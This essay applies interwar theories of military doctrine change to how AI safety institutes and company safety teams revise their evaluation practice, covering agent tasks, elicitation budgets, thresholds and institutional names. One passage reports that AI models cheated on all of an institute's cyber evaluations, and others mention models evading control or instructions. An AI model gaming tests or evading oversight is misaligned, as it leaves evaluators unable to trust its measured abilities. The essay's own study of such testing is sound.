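# What interwar military innovation suggests about how AI safety institutes revise their evaluation practice

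## Doctrine in armed forces and in AI safety institutes

Between 1919 and 1939 the major powers had access to much the same military technology, including tanks, aircraft carriers, radio and, towards the end, radar, but they used it very differently. In 1914 their armies and navies had resembled one another down to the size of a battalion and the design of a battleship. By 1940 the German army massed its tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and aircraft, while the French army, which had at least as many tanks, spread a large share of them among its infantry. Britain and Germany both had working radar, but Britain went further in building it into a system for directing fighters. Until September 1939 nobody could be sure which of these choices was right. Smaller wars in Ethiopia, Spain and China provided some evidence, but it was ambiguous enough to support competing views. Historians and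 political scientists still disagree about why forces with similar means prepared for such different wars.

Organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities have a similar task. The systems change from month to month, and the testers must revise their tests before a disaster shows which tests were wrong.

### Doctrine, innovation and adaptation

Doctrine is an organisation's settled, shared rules for how it does its main task. An armed force's main task is fighting, so its doctrine covers questions like whether tanks move at the pace of the infantry or ahead of it. Some of it is written in manuals, and the rest is in what officers learn at staff college and what units practise.

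Military innovation is a major change in how a service fights, with matching changes in organisation and equipment. A service that only buys tanks has not innovated in this sense. Many scholars add that the change must have made the force more effective, but that condition is hard to apply in peacetime, when nobody yet knows whether it has been met, and it leaves out reforms that were made confidently and failed. Without that condition, an innovation can leave a service worse off.

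*So You Want to Study Military Adaptation and Innovation?* (From the Green Notebook, 2018) explains that the historian Williamson Murray distinguished innovation, which happens in peacetime, from adaptation, which happens in war. Armies at war have little time but can use the results of combat to correct their mistakes, while armies at peace have time to think a problem through but no combat to test their answers. A HistoryNet review of Murray's work adds that a peacetime army can only plan against its most likely future enemy, which may turn out to be the wrong one.

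Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, borrows the historian Michael Howard's comparison of a military in peacetime to a surgeon who stops operating on people, spends twenty or thirty years reading books and practising on rubber dummies, and then returns to the operating theatre. Such a surgeon would be expected to make mistakes. Murray therefore sets a modest standard for peacetime doctrine. He argues that every service will get part of the next war wrong, so it should aim to be less wrong than the enemy and then to adapt faster.

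The political scientist Wirtz (2023) considers it a common misperception that most militaries are hidebound. Murray argues that armed forces rarely study the last war and that, when they do, they tend to pick out what agrees with their preconceptions. He therefore thinks the charge that generals prepare for the last war is close to backwards. He counts only two major efforts to learn from the First World War, one at the headquarters of the American expeditionary force and one in Germany. The German general Hans von Seeckt set up fifty-seven committees and told them to ask four questions, which someone reviewing a failed AI test could also ask: which situations nobody had foreseen before the war, how well prewar views had coped with them, what guidelines the new weapons had produced, and which new problems still had no solution.

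The interwar services also had the advantage of seeing roughly how warfare was changing, though not where the changes would lead. Murray points out that combined-arms tactics, submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had all appeared in early form by November 1918. The US Navy also had a definite opponent in mind, Japan, and worked on the problems of a Pacific war from the early 1920s. The US Army Air Corps had no specific opponent, and its theories of air war were largely unprovable until the fighting started. By then, in Murray's judgement, its doctrine had become dogma, so it had to learn the same lessons several times and lost many lives in doing so.

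Murray warns anyone drawing lessons from these cases that historians work backwards from the known outcome and tend to leave out the arguments and accidents that made the choices hard at the time.

### Safety institutes, company teams and their frameworks

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three functions are to test AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute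 (still abbreviated AISI).

The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the reference entry *US AI Safety Institute*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name by 12 October, so the second change probably happened between those dates.

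CAISI's work depends on voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have agreed to testing before and after release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft practices for measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

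Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, have belonged since November 2024 to an international network of such bodies, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The British, American and international names have now all dropped the word "safety". The American centre's remit is narrower than the British institute's was in 2023, but a change of name does not prove a change of practice.

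Most testing of the newest models takes place inside the companies that build them. A company's safety team tests its models and advises on whether the company may train them further, use them or release them. The team works under a safety framework, a published document in which the developer states which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

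These documents centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, at which the company promises further safeguards. When recent models crossed new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, developers responded with stronger protections, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recounts. A framework is the closest thing an AI company has to a doctrinal manual, and as with a manual, the staff's daily practice may differ from it.

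### Evaluation practice and its five parts

The counterpart of doctrine in these organisations is evaluation practice: what they test, under what conditions, how they read the results and what follows. It has five parts:

- which risks the organisation tests for
- which models it tests, and when
- how hard it works to draw out a model's best performance
- how it interprets the results
- what decision follows from them

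A hypothetical example shows how the parts relate. Suppose an institute wants to know whether models could help criminals break into computer networks. It asks each model several hundred questions about hacking, and a program scores the answers. Its staff now want to replace the questions with long agent tasks, in which a model works alone for hours with software tools, trying to reach a protected file in a simulated network. This resembles a real change at AISI, which wrote up its experience with question-and-answer tests in September 2024 and reported in early 2026 on seven models it had tested on two purpose-built simulated networks. The two methods overlapped, since AISI was already running some agent tests by May 2024.

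Questions test what a model knows, and so what a person could learn from it, while agent tasks test what a model can do alone. Agent tasks therefore bring in the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain what a system does. In 2023 the UK government listed this risk among four areas for early testing, along with help for malicious actors, harm to society, and the strength of a system's safeguards. CAISSI's remit, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Two institutes could therefore run the same agent task, one to test only for hacking and the other to look also for signs that the model was evading its instructions.

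Long agent tasks also change the timetable. In October 2024 AISI explained that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available, and late that year it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A quick question test fits into the weeks before a launch. Long agent tasks take more time, and somebody has to build the network first, so the imagined institute must either test fewer models or get them earlier. There is a case for earlier access anyway, because some dangers exist before any public release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful action by the systems themselves. With open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the test may come too late to affect the release. CAISI's evaluation of the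 Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 could warn users and officials, but the developer had already released the model.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, through tools, instructions and computing budget. For a list of questions, this is largely a matter of wording. With agents, the budget can decide the result, because a model that has to stop after a fixed amount of computing fails a task it might have finished. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, a post from the summer of 2026, AISI also reported that a higher cap changed both the agents' measured ability and how fast the frontier appeared to move. An institute that kept its old cap would therefore misjudge both. The founding paper of 2023 already had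 a name for testers underestimating a system, the "evaluation-capability gap".

Someone then has to interpret the new scores, and the old ones are a poor guide. If an attack needs twenty steps, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete it in about 36 per cent of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it will complete the attack about 82 per cent of the time. A four-point gain on single questions can therefore more than double the success rate on a long task. Real agents recover from some mistakes, and real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why success on long tasks can climb steeply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success on hour-long software tasks at under 5 per cent in late 2023 and over 40 per cent two years later.

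A model may also pass an evaluation by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can grade a list of questions by checking the answers, but with an agent they must also go through long transcripts of its actions to check how it reached the result. AISI has built software for this.

The last part is the decision. AISI's findings go to companies, national security officials and other governments, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits them with helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". A company's framework is supposed to determine what it decides. But if the framework's threshold is a score on the old question test, a worrying result on the new agent task triggers no action until someone rewrites the threshold. According to AISI's *International evaluation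 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited means to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The network's first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), likewise puts the purpose of a test ahead of the choice of test.

An institute that built the simulated network but kept its old computing caps, launch-week timetable and thresholds would resemble an army that bought tanks but left its infantry manual unchanged. This parallel is an inference that neither Murray nor AISI draws. It can still be used to judge the record since 2023, by counting a new kind of test as a major change in evaluation practice only if the other parts of that practice have changed to match.

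### Military roles and their nearest counterparts

The comparison also needs a cast. Some of the military roles have a plausible counterpart in AI testing, and others have hardly any.

| Military role | Nearest AI counterpart | Strength of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Service (army, navy, air force) | Safety institute or company safety team | Fair. Each works by rules of its own, but a service also does the fighting, while testers report and advise. |
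| War college | Institutes' research staff; the international network's meetings | Weak. A war college trained the officers who would later command. The network writes guidance and has no pupils. |
| Minister | For an institute, the responsible minister; for a company team, the chief executive and board | Good for institutes. Weaker for companies, whose leaders also profit from the product under test. |
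| Enemy | Criminals who misuse models; models that evade control; the pace of AI progress | Weak. No single opponent plans against the institute. |

Even identifying the responsible minister can be hard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the American centre in about April 2026, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters, so by the autumn its staff answered to more than one political superior. The powers that ministers and officials like these hold over developers vary by country.

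The comparison between armed forces and safety institutes is least reliable when it comes to the enemy. Criminals who misuse a model think and adapt, much as a hostile navy does, but there are many of them and the institute knows few. The pace of progress, another possible counterpart to the enemy, has no intentions. The model is the thing under test, yet it may also behave like an opponent of the test, as the cheating results suggest. Without a fixed adversary, a safety institute is closer to the Army Air Corps than to the US Navy, which is not an encouraging precedent.

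Most writers who draw lessons from the interwar years draw them for armed forces. Murray gave the first of his lectures in a series for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, when the Pentagon wanted to transform its forces, and From the Green Notebook is written for military readers. Later authors who bring in AI mostly ask how armies, navies and air forces should use it. No one seems to have applied the interwar lessons to AI safety institutes, so the comparison has to be built largely from separate evidence about armed forces and about the institutes. The British founding paper does contain one comparison from Cold War military history, in which Michelle Donelan, then the minister responsible, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

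## Four explanations of why armed forces change doctrine in peacetime

By the spring of 1940 the main powers' choices in armour, carriers and radar were as follows.

| Technology | Country | Use by 1939–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | Germany | Tanks massed in divisions with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers |
| Armour | Britain | A few tank-heavy armoured formations, and slower tanks to support infantry |
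| Armour | France | Some mechanised and armoured divisions, with many tanks spread among the infantry |
| Carriers | United States | Large air groups able to strike on their own, in a fleet that still put battleships first |
| Carriers | Japan | Highly trained air groups, on carriers still divided between fleets |
| Carriers | Britain | Small air groups, mainly for scouting and for slowing enemy ships |
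| Radar | Britain | Coastal stations feeding a national system that directed fighters |
| Radar | Germany | Good sets, with few links to fighter control |
| Radar | United States | First army and navy sets, with no national warning network yet |

Murray and the historian Allan Millett collected studies of all nine cases in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996). Britain built the first tanks and aircraft carriers, yet by 1940 it led only in radar, so a talent for invention does not explain much.

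The defence analyst Adam Grissom surveyed the research in 2006 and sorted the explanations into four schools. He did not treat technology or fear of foreign armies as separate schools, because at best they make a change possible without determining what it will be. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) updated the survey and kept the same four schools.

### Civil-military relations

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen used two theories to compare France, Britain and Germany between the wars. Organisation theory assumes that members of a large bureaucracy want money, autonomy, prestige and a predictable working life, so officers will mostly keep the doctrine they have. Posen also expected officers to prefer attack to defence, partly because attacking is complicated and so justifies a bigger budget. According to balance-of-power theory, ministers begin to fear losing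 a war when a rival state grows stronger, so they look closely at their generals' plans and demand changes.

Ministers seldom know enough to write doctrine themselves, so they need a maverick, a member of the service who persistently opposes its accepted doctrine and is willing to work with politicians. In Posen's account, a growing threat alarms ministers, who intervene, mavericks supply the professional knowledge, and the service gives way. His best case is the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, which ministers favoured in the late 1930s while the air staff preferred bombers.

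It would count against the account if services often reformed themselves without ministers intervening, as the German army largely did after 1918. It would also count against it if ministers ignored a growing threat, or intervened for reasons unrelated to one.

Posen has since given another reason why officers hold on to doctrine. In an essay that the Niskanen Center discusses, he argues that doctrine reduces uncertainty. Armed forces face more uncertainty than other public bodies because politicians may interfere, realistic practice is scarce, and combat is chaotic. An officer who proposes a new doctrine asks colleagues to give up some of the certainty that the old one provides.

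### Competition within a service

Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thought that reform begins inside the service, among officers whom their colleagues already respect. These officers come to believe that the conditions of war are changing. They work out a "new theory of victory", an account of how their side would win the next war, and turn it into tasks that units can train for. Then they open a promotion path for younger officers who specialise in those tasks. The change is secure once the younger officers reach senior command, which can take a generation. Rosen's best interwar case is the US Navy, where aviators gained a route to high command.

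Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, stresses that ministers and intelligence about what particular enemies are building contribute little to peacetime reform of this kind. Rosen also has less faith in mavericks than Posen does. He doubts that a maverick can change a service, even with a minister's backing, because other officers do not accept mavericks as their own.

The US Army's recovery between the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991 supports Rosen on this point. In the Strategic Studies Institute's *An Army Transformed* (2010), the American officer Suzanne Nielsen credits the recovery mainly to military leaders. Politicians set the budget and ended conscription, but officers decided how to respond. A single organisation, the Training and Doctrine Command, had enough authority to coordinate changes in training, equipment, personnel policy and doctrine. Even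 so, the recovery took about two decades.

If a service changed its doctrine within two or three years, before any new specialists could have risen to senior rank, that would count against Rosen's explanation. It would also count against his explanation if a service promoted the specialists but kept planning for the same war.

Rosen's 1988 definition of a major innovation, quoted in *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), requires one of a service's main branches to change how it operates and how it relates to the other branches, and to abandon or downgrade some of its traditional missions. By that standard, adding agent tasks would be a major innovation for a safety institute only if it also gave its old question tests less weight. Isaacson and his colleagues thought the definition too narrow. They pointed to the North Vietnamese army, which used old infantry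 tactics with great skill against American airpower and armour.

### Rivalry between services

Services also compete with one another for money and missions. When a budget cut or a new weapon threatens one service's share, its leaders look for a mission that would protect it and develop a doctrine to support their claim. Haelig reports an argument that this competition may produce more change than competition between branches of the same service, because the services have roughly equal influence and none can silence another, whereas a dominant branch can often silence a weak one.

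Andrew Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986) is the usual starting point. It describes how the US Army redesigned its divisions for an atomic battlefield in the 1950s, when nuclear weapons had made the Air Force the favoured service. Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Coté studied the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The missiles are probably the school's best case, since they gave the Navy a large part in nuclear deterrence, which the Air Force had regarded as its own.

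This evidence comes from the United States during the Cold War, and interwar evidence supports the idea that rivalry between services drives doctrine less well. Strategic bombing, the theory that bombers could win a war by attacking an enemy's cities and industry, gave airmen a good argument for a service independent of the army and navy. The political scientist Elizabeth Kier compared how British and French airmen used that argument. The Royal Air Force won its independence fairly easily, yet remained devoted to strategic bombing long after its position was safe. French airmen struggled much harder for independence but endorsed the theory only half-heartedly. If rivalry had driven doctrine, the French should have been more committed to strategic bombing than the British.

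The school would also have trouble explaining why a service changed its doctrine by agreement with another, as the US Air Force did when it adopted bombing methods to support AirLand Battle, the Army's doctrine of the 1980s.

### Organisational culture

Kier's own explanation, in *Imagining War* (1997), is that officers see their choices through their organisation's culture, by which she means the assumptions, values, norms, beliefs and formal knowledge that its members share. This culture can vary between armies, so it is not a "military mind" common to all officers. It can also differ from the culture of the surrounding society, so it is not national character.

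In her account, domestic politics sets a constraint, such as the length of military service, and the army's culture then determines which doctrines its officers think possible within that constraint. Neither factor determines doctrine alone. *The Sources of Military Change* (Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, 2002) describes three ways in which doctrine can change on a cultural view: senior leaders reshape the culture, an external shock forces a change, or the service copies a foreign military.

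Cultural explanations can easily become circular, because a scholar can look at what an army did, infer that its culture favoured it, and then cite the culture as the cause. Isaacson and his colleagues left the cultural perspective out of their own work because they doubted that it could predict much. To avoid circularity, Kier needs evidence of officers' beliefs from before the doctrine was adopted and a reason to think those beliefs were sincere, and her French case has both.

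### The French army and its conscripts

French war plans in the 1920s were offensive. Germany had more people and more industry, so planners reasoned that France would lose a long war and had to strike early, advancing into Germany and cutting it in two. Philippe Pétain wanted a continuous defended frontier, while Ferdinand Foch, Joseph Joffre and others wanted fortified regions from which the army could attack. The generals also argued about tanks, and some officers wanted independent tank units. Kier uses these disputes to reject the popular explanation that the slaughter at Verdun had left French officers unable to imagine anything but defence.

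The turning point was a conscription law passed for reasons of domestic politics. Since the nineteenth century the French Left had feared that long-serving soldiers would follow a general against the republic. The Right, remembering the workers' rising of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871, wanted long-serving soldiers because it trusted them to restore order. Both sides accepted that a man could learn to use his weapons in a year, but they disagreed about whether the army should keep him longer to teach him obedience. The centre-left won a parliamentary majority in 1924, and in 1928 the term of service fell to one year.

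The army had opposed one-year conscription and now had to plan around it. Its officers believed that one-year conscripts could hold prepared positions but could not attack, and would struggle with modern equipment. Pétain called the professional army "above all an offensive instrument". General Maxime Weygand thought that service of less than two years had profoundly changed what the French army could do. The war plans became defensive in 1929. The doctrine of the "methodical battle" held units to strict timetables and left decisions to senior commanders, so inexperienced troops had little to improvise.

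The law did not require this response, and Kier argues that another army might have trained the same conscripts to attack. The French army had money, since in 1936 the Popular Front government added five billion francs to the nine billion that Maurice Gamelin, the chief of the general staff, had requested. French officers kept close track of German doctrine, and some of them advocated massed armour. They also knew that the German army had attacked successfully with reservists in 1914.

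Her best evidence that the belief was sincere comes from before the First World War. French intelligence had reported that Germany would put reserve troops in the front line. French commanders did not think such troops could attack, so they dismissed the reports and underestimated the German offensive by at least 680,000 men. Nobody benefits from that kind of mistake, so it is hard to treat the belief as a bargaining position. French negotiators at the Versailles peace talks also preferred to leave Germany with a conscript army, which they considered less dangerous than a small professional one. The British, who also wanted a weak Germany, insisted on the small professional army.

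Even Charles de Gaulle, the best-known French advocate of armoured attack, shared the belief. In the 1930s he proposed seven armoured divisions manned by 100,000 professionals, each serving six years. He knew the Left would never accept a professional force, but he would not entrust the tanks to conscripts. The high command objected that his plan would split the army in two and strip the conscript units of their best officers. When he took his case to the politician Paul Reynaud, his reputation in the army collapsed and the high command dropped him from the promotion list.

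Posen argues instead that France, which was weaker than Germany and needed British help, adopted a defensive posture to avoid looking aggressive to Britain and hoped to shift some of the burden of fighting to its ally. Kier replies mainly that the plans became defensive four years before Hitler took power and six years before Germany reintroduced conscription. At the time, the army repeatedly linked the change to the length of service, not to German strength. In the 1920s, French weakness had also been the argument for attacking early, so weakness alone could justify either doctrine.

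Kier found no sign that anyone in Paris or London worried about how an offensive doctrine would look. France had been willing to annoy Britain, for instance by occupying the Ruhr, and its war plans were meant to draw the German army into Belgium, where it would threaten British security. The plan for Belgium seems to support Posen as much as Kier, because France was relying on an ally if it planned to make sure that Britain had to fight.

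Posen's claim about ministers fits the evidence less well. The decisive civilian act was the 1928 law shortening military service, and the politicians who passed it were thinking about enemies at home. When the German threat grew, ministers mostly left doctrine to the generals. Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland and Belgium's declaration of neutrality, both in 1936, weakened France's position, but neither led French ministers to demand a new doctrine. A defender of Posen could still argue that parliament felt free to shorten service only because Germany was disarmed in 1928. That would make the balance of power a background condition, a much smaller role than Posen gives it.

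Kier's account also faces a difficulty, because French doctrine stayed defensive after France returned to two-year service in 1935. France extended service partly because few children had been born during the First World War, which left the army short of recruits. By then the army had also spent six years planning and building for defence. The extension therefore does not refute her account of how the doctrine began, but it suggests that habit and sunk costs kept the doctrine in place more than the original constraint did.

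Historians also dispute how much the doctrine mattered. Porch (2000), in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, argues that France and Britain lost because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. If he is right, Kier may have correctly explained why France chose its doctrine, but not why it was defeated.

### Change from below

In all four schools, somebody senior decides and the units carry it out. Grissom objected that this leaves out changes that begin in the field. One of his examples comes from the Spanish Civil War, where German gunners used their 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun against Soviet-built tanks. A German army review of 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, yet it later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War. The US Marines also based much of their interwar doctrine for small wars on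 what officers had learned on campaign.

Some studies of organisational learning describe field units that report problems and headquarters that then decide on a remedy. Grissom did not count this as bottom-up change, because only the information came from below. Rosen's theory is top-down by the same test, because in it senior officers choose the new tasks and open the promotion path. Haelig nevertheless calls it bottom-up, apparently because the push for change comes from inside the service and not from ministers.

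Much of the work that Griffin reviews answers Grissom's call, and most of it concerns Iraq and Afghanistan. Farrell studied how British units changed their methods in the Afghan province of Helmand between 2006 and 2009, and James Russell did the same for American units in Iraq. Others asked whether such changes lasted. Sergio Catignani, who also studied the British army, found that skilful improvisation by units may reduce the pressure on the wider organisation to learn. Nina Kollars studied the armed "gun trucks" that American soldiers built to protect their convoys, and similarly concluded that informal networks solved the immediate problem without necessarily producing a permanent change.

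An informal fix needs somebody with a budget to adopt it. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) describes how, in 2021, the intelligence staff of an American division thought of tethering commercial drones to fighting vehicles. The idea is now on its way to becoming an official Army programme.

Griffin notes that this literature includes few good studies of learning from below in peacetime. Either such learning is rare then, or scholars have not looked for it. In a safety institute, the nearest equivalent would be a tester who repairs a faulty task and tells only the colleagues at the next desk. The results would improve, but managers would never find out that the standard task was faulty.

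### Whether the theories can be combined

Griffin's main worry is that scholars from different schools usually present their findings as additions to one another's work, although their underlying assumptions conflict. Posen's theory requires threats to exist independently of anyone's beliefs, and ministers to be able to judge them well or badly. In a thoroughly cultural account, what counts as a threat depends partly on the observers' beliefs. Griffin complains that cultural scholars rarely go this far, and instead treat threats and technology as the real causes and let culture shape the details. Even Kier, he says, qualifies her claim that culture has independent causal power.

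Dima Adamsky compared how the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel responded to new military information technology. Americans led its development, but Soviet thinkers were the first to see that it would change the character of war, even though their country was the least able to build it. The Israelis were the first to use it in battle, for narrowly tactical purposes. This looks like strong evidence that culture affects what people notice, but Adamsky was careful to present his findings as compatible with theories that start from external causes.

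Griffin blames the field's closeness to its subject. Many of its scholars are officers, teach officers, or depend on armed forces for access and money, so they favour practical advice over arguments about theory. Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey (2025), in *Organising Military Innovation*, take up this criticism and ask whose interests the practical research serves. People who study AI safety institutes and company safety teams should probably expect the same pressure, because they also often depend on the organisations they study for access.

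Haelig cites a 1994 study by Bradd Hayes, a US Navy captain, who found that no single theory was dominant and recommended using them together. That may be sensible advice for a planner, since real reforms have several causes. It is less useful for testing whether a theory is true, because an analyst who can add political or cultural factors as needed can explain any outcome.

### Four predictions about safety institutes

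Isaacson and his colleagues applied the theories more strictly by turning them into signs that intelligence analysts could use to judge which foreign armies were likely to innovate. A serious external threat was a reason to innovate. Senior "product champions" and career paths open to reformers made success more likely, and recent failure possibly did too. They tested the signs on Israel, North Vietnam and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay, all cases of successful innovation. They also warned that the signs indicate probabilities and mean little without knowledge of a country's strategy.

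We can also use the four schools to predict how a safety institute will revise its evaluation practice. These predictions are inferences, because the work in all four schools is about armed forces.

| School | An institute revises its practice when… | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-military relations | a minister alarmed by a new threat demands it, with help from dissenting staff | The revision came before the minister's demand |
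| Competition within a service | specialists in the new kind of test gain senior posts | The practice changes while the old specialists keep those posts |
| Rivalry between services | another body competes for its budget or its testing work | The institute revises with no competitor in sight |
| Organisational culture | an outside decision limits its work, and staff respond as their existing beliefs suggest | Institutes with different beliefs respond to the same limit in the same way |

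Rosen's prediction has to be adapted to a shorter period, because even the oldest institute is only three years old and nobody has had time to rise through the ranks in his sense. A fair version would look at who leads the testing teams and whether they were appointed before or after the tests changed. For the rivalry prediction, an intelligence agency or an independent evaluator such as METR might stand in for the rival service.

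An institute may also revise its published methods for reasons that have little to do with better testing. Griffin mentions that Kjell Inge Bjerga and Torunn Laugen Haaland, who studied Norway's joint military doctrine, found that a small state's new doctrine can serve important purposes unrelated to how well its forces fight. Similarly, an institute might adopt the international network's guidance to show that it belongs to the network.

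Britain's institute was running some agent tests nine months before it changed its name, so the new emphasis on security cannot have caused it to start them. Posen's explanation could still account for the tests, because the government's founding paper had already asked for early tests of loss of control. Rosen's could too, if specialists in agents had by then taken over the senior technical posts.

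The French army's history also fits more than one theory. France's weakness and need for allies fit Posen's theory, and the conscription law fits Kier's. De Gaulle's treatment fits Rosen's, since an army that blocks the career of its leading advocate of armour is unlikely to adopt his doctrine. *France in the Age of Total War* (Porch, 2022) describes defence planning hampered by political division and by rivalry between and within the services, which also fits the rivalry school. Some accounts switch theories without remark. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* applies Rosen's ideas to the British and German air forces, but it explains Germany's choices by the country's position among potential enemies, which is closer to Posen's theory.

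Kier could argue effectively against Posen because French staff papers show what officers decided, when, and what reasons they gave. The equivalents for a safety institute would be ministers' instructions, records of appointments and minutes of meetings about test design, few of which are public. An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a theory gets the order of events wrong, but will find it much harder to choose between theories that get it right.

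## Mavericks, senior patrons and career paths

Posen's theory depends on mavericks, while Rosen doubts that they change much even with a minister's support. Two American officers in the 1920s allow a comparison, because both wanted their country to take military aircraft seriously but went about it in opposite ways. Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell of the Army Air Service attacked his superiors in the newspapers and before Congress. Rear Admiral William Moffett spent nearly twelve years running a bureau in Washington, where he worked on budgets, appointments and promotions.

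### Mitchell's campaign and court martial

Mitchell led American airmen in France during the First World War and worked closely with Hugh Trenchard, who later headed the Royal Air Force. Britain formed that service in April 1918 by merging its army and naval air arms, and Mitchell wanted the United States to do the same. He argued that aircraft had made the battleship obsolete and that the Navy's leaders were too attached to it to admit this.

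*'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021) describes how Billy Mitchell used a congressional hearing in February 1921 to press the Navy into letting his crews bomb captured German warships. That summer they sank several in public view, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*. This was the high point of his campaign. The joint Army and Navy report on the bombing did not criticise the Navy, his Army superiors disliked his demand for a separate air force, and he was soon sent on a tour abroad.

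In 1925 Mitchell lost his post as assistant chief of the Air Service and went to Texas as a colonel. After the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm that September, he told reporters that the War and Navy Departments were guilty of incompetence, criminal negligence and "almost treasonable administration" of national defence. An Army court-martial found him guilty in December and suspended him for five years. He resigned early in 1926.

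By then he had also lost the argument. President Coolidge had asked a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to examine military aviation, and before the verdict the board recommended that the Army and Navy keep separate air arms. The United States did not create an independent air force until 1947.

The Navy also campaigned in public. In 1925 its intelligence office gave officers a set of papers to use with newspaper editors and rotary clubs. One paper described the Royal Air Force as "a service of no traditions and no accomplishments" and complained that the captain of a British carrier had no authority over the flyers on board.

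### Moffett and the four steps of Rosen's mechanism

Congress created the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in July 1921. Moffett was its first chief and held the post until he died in the crash of the airship *Akron* in 1933. His career illustrates Rosen's four-step mechanism.

Innovation starts with a patron, a senior figure who protects the advocates of a new doctrine and gives them posts, money and promotion. William Moffett, who led the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, had commanded a battleship, so other admirals could not easily dismiss him as an enthusiast who knew nothing about fleets. His bureau bought the Navy's aircraft. He also fought for years with the Bureau of Navigation, which managed personnel, over who should decide aviators' assignments.

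The patron then makes the new work a recognised speciality. Some naval aviators wanted a separate corps with its own promotion list. Moffett opposed this and kept them among the line officers, who were eligible to command ships. A separate corps would have spared aviators from competing with battleship officers, but it would also have prevented them from commanding the fleet.

Promotion is the third step. A board of battleship officers tends to favour candidates with careers like their own, and a lieutenant who has spent six years at air stations has less of the experience they value. Unless somebody makes sure that flying counts towards promotion, able young officers will see older aviators passed over and avoid aviation.

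Congress helped with command posts by passing a law in June 1926 that reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications. The law accepted naval aviation observers as well as aviators, though Horwood and Price, like most historians, describe it as requiring an aviator. Observers took a shorter course and did not have to qualify as pilots. Moffett had qualified as one in 1922. The wider wording mattered because few of the Navy's early pilots were senior enough in 1926 to command a large ship.

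The law gave ambitious captains a reason to learn about flying. Ernest King qualified as a pilot in 1927, at 48, and later commanded the carrier *Lexington*. William Halsey qualified in 1935, at 52, and took command of the *Saratoga*. The Navy turned some of its senior officers into specialists, so it did not have to wait a generation for its junior specialists to rise.

The law applied to the captains of ships, not the commanders of fleets. At the Battle of Midway in 1942, neither of the admirals commanding the American carriers, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, was an aviator. The career path secured aviation's place in the Navy many years before it put aviators in charge.

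### What Mitchell may have contributed

Like Moffett, Rear Admiral William Sims was a senior advocate of aviation in the Navy. He was president of the Naval War College, and Horwood and Price note that officers had to graduate from it to become admirals. At the February 1921 hearing where Mitchell demanded his bombing trials, Sims called the aeroplane "a fundamental weapon". He proposed turning six unfinished battleships into carriers, and suggested that the carrier might become a more powerful capital ship than the battleship.

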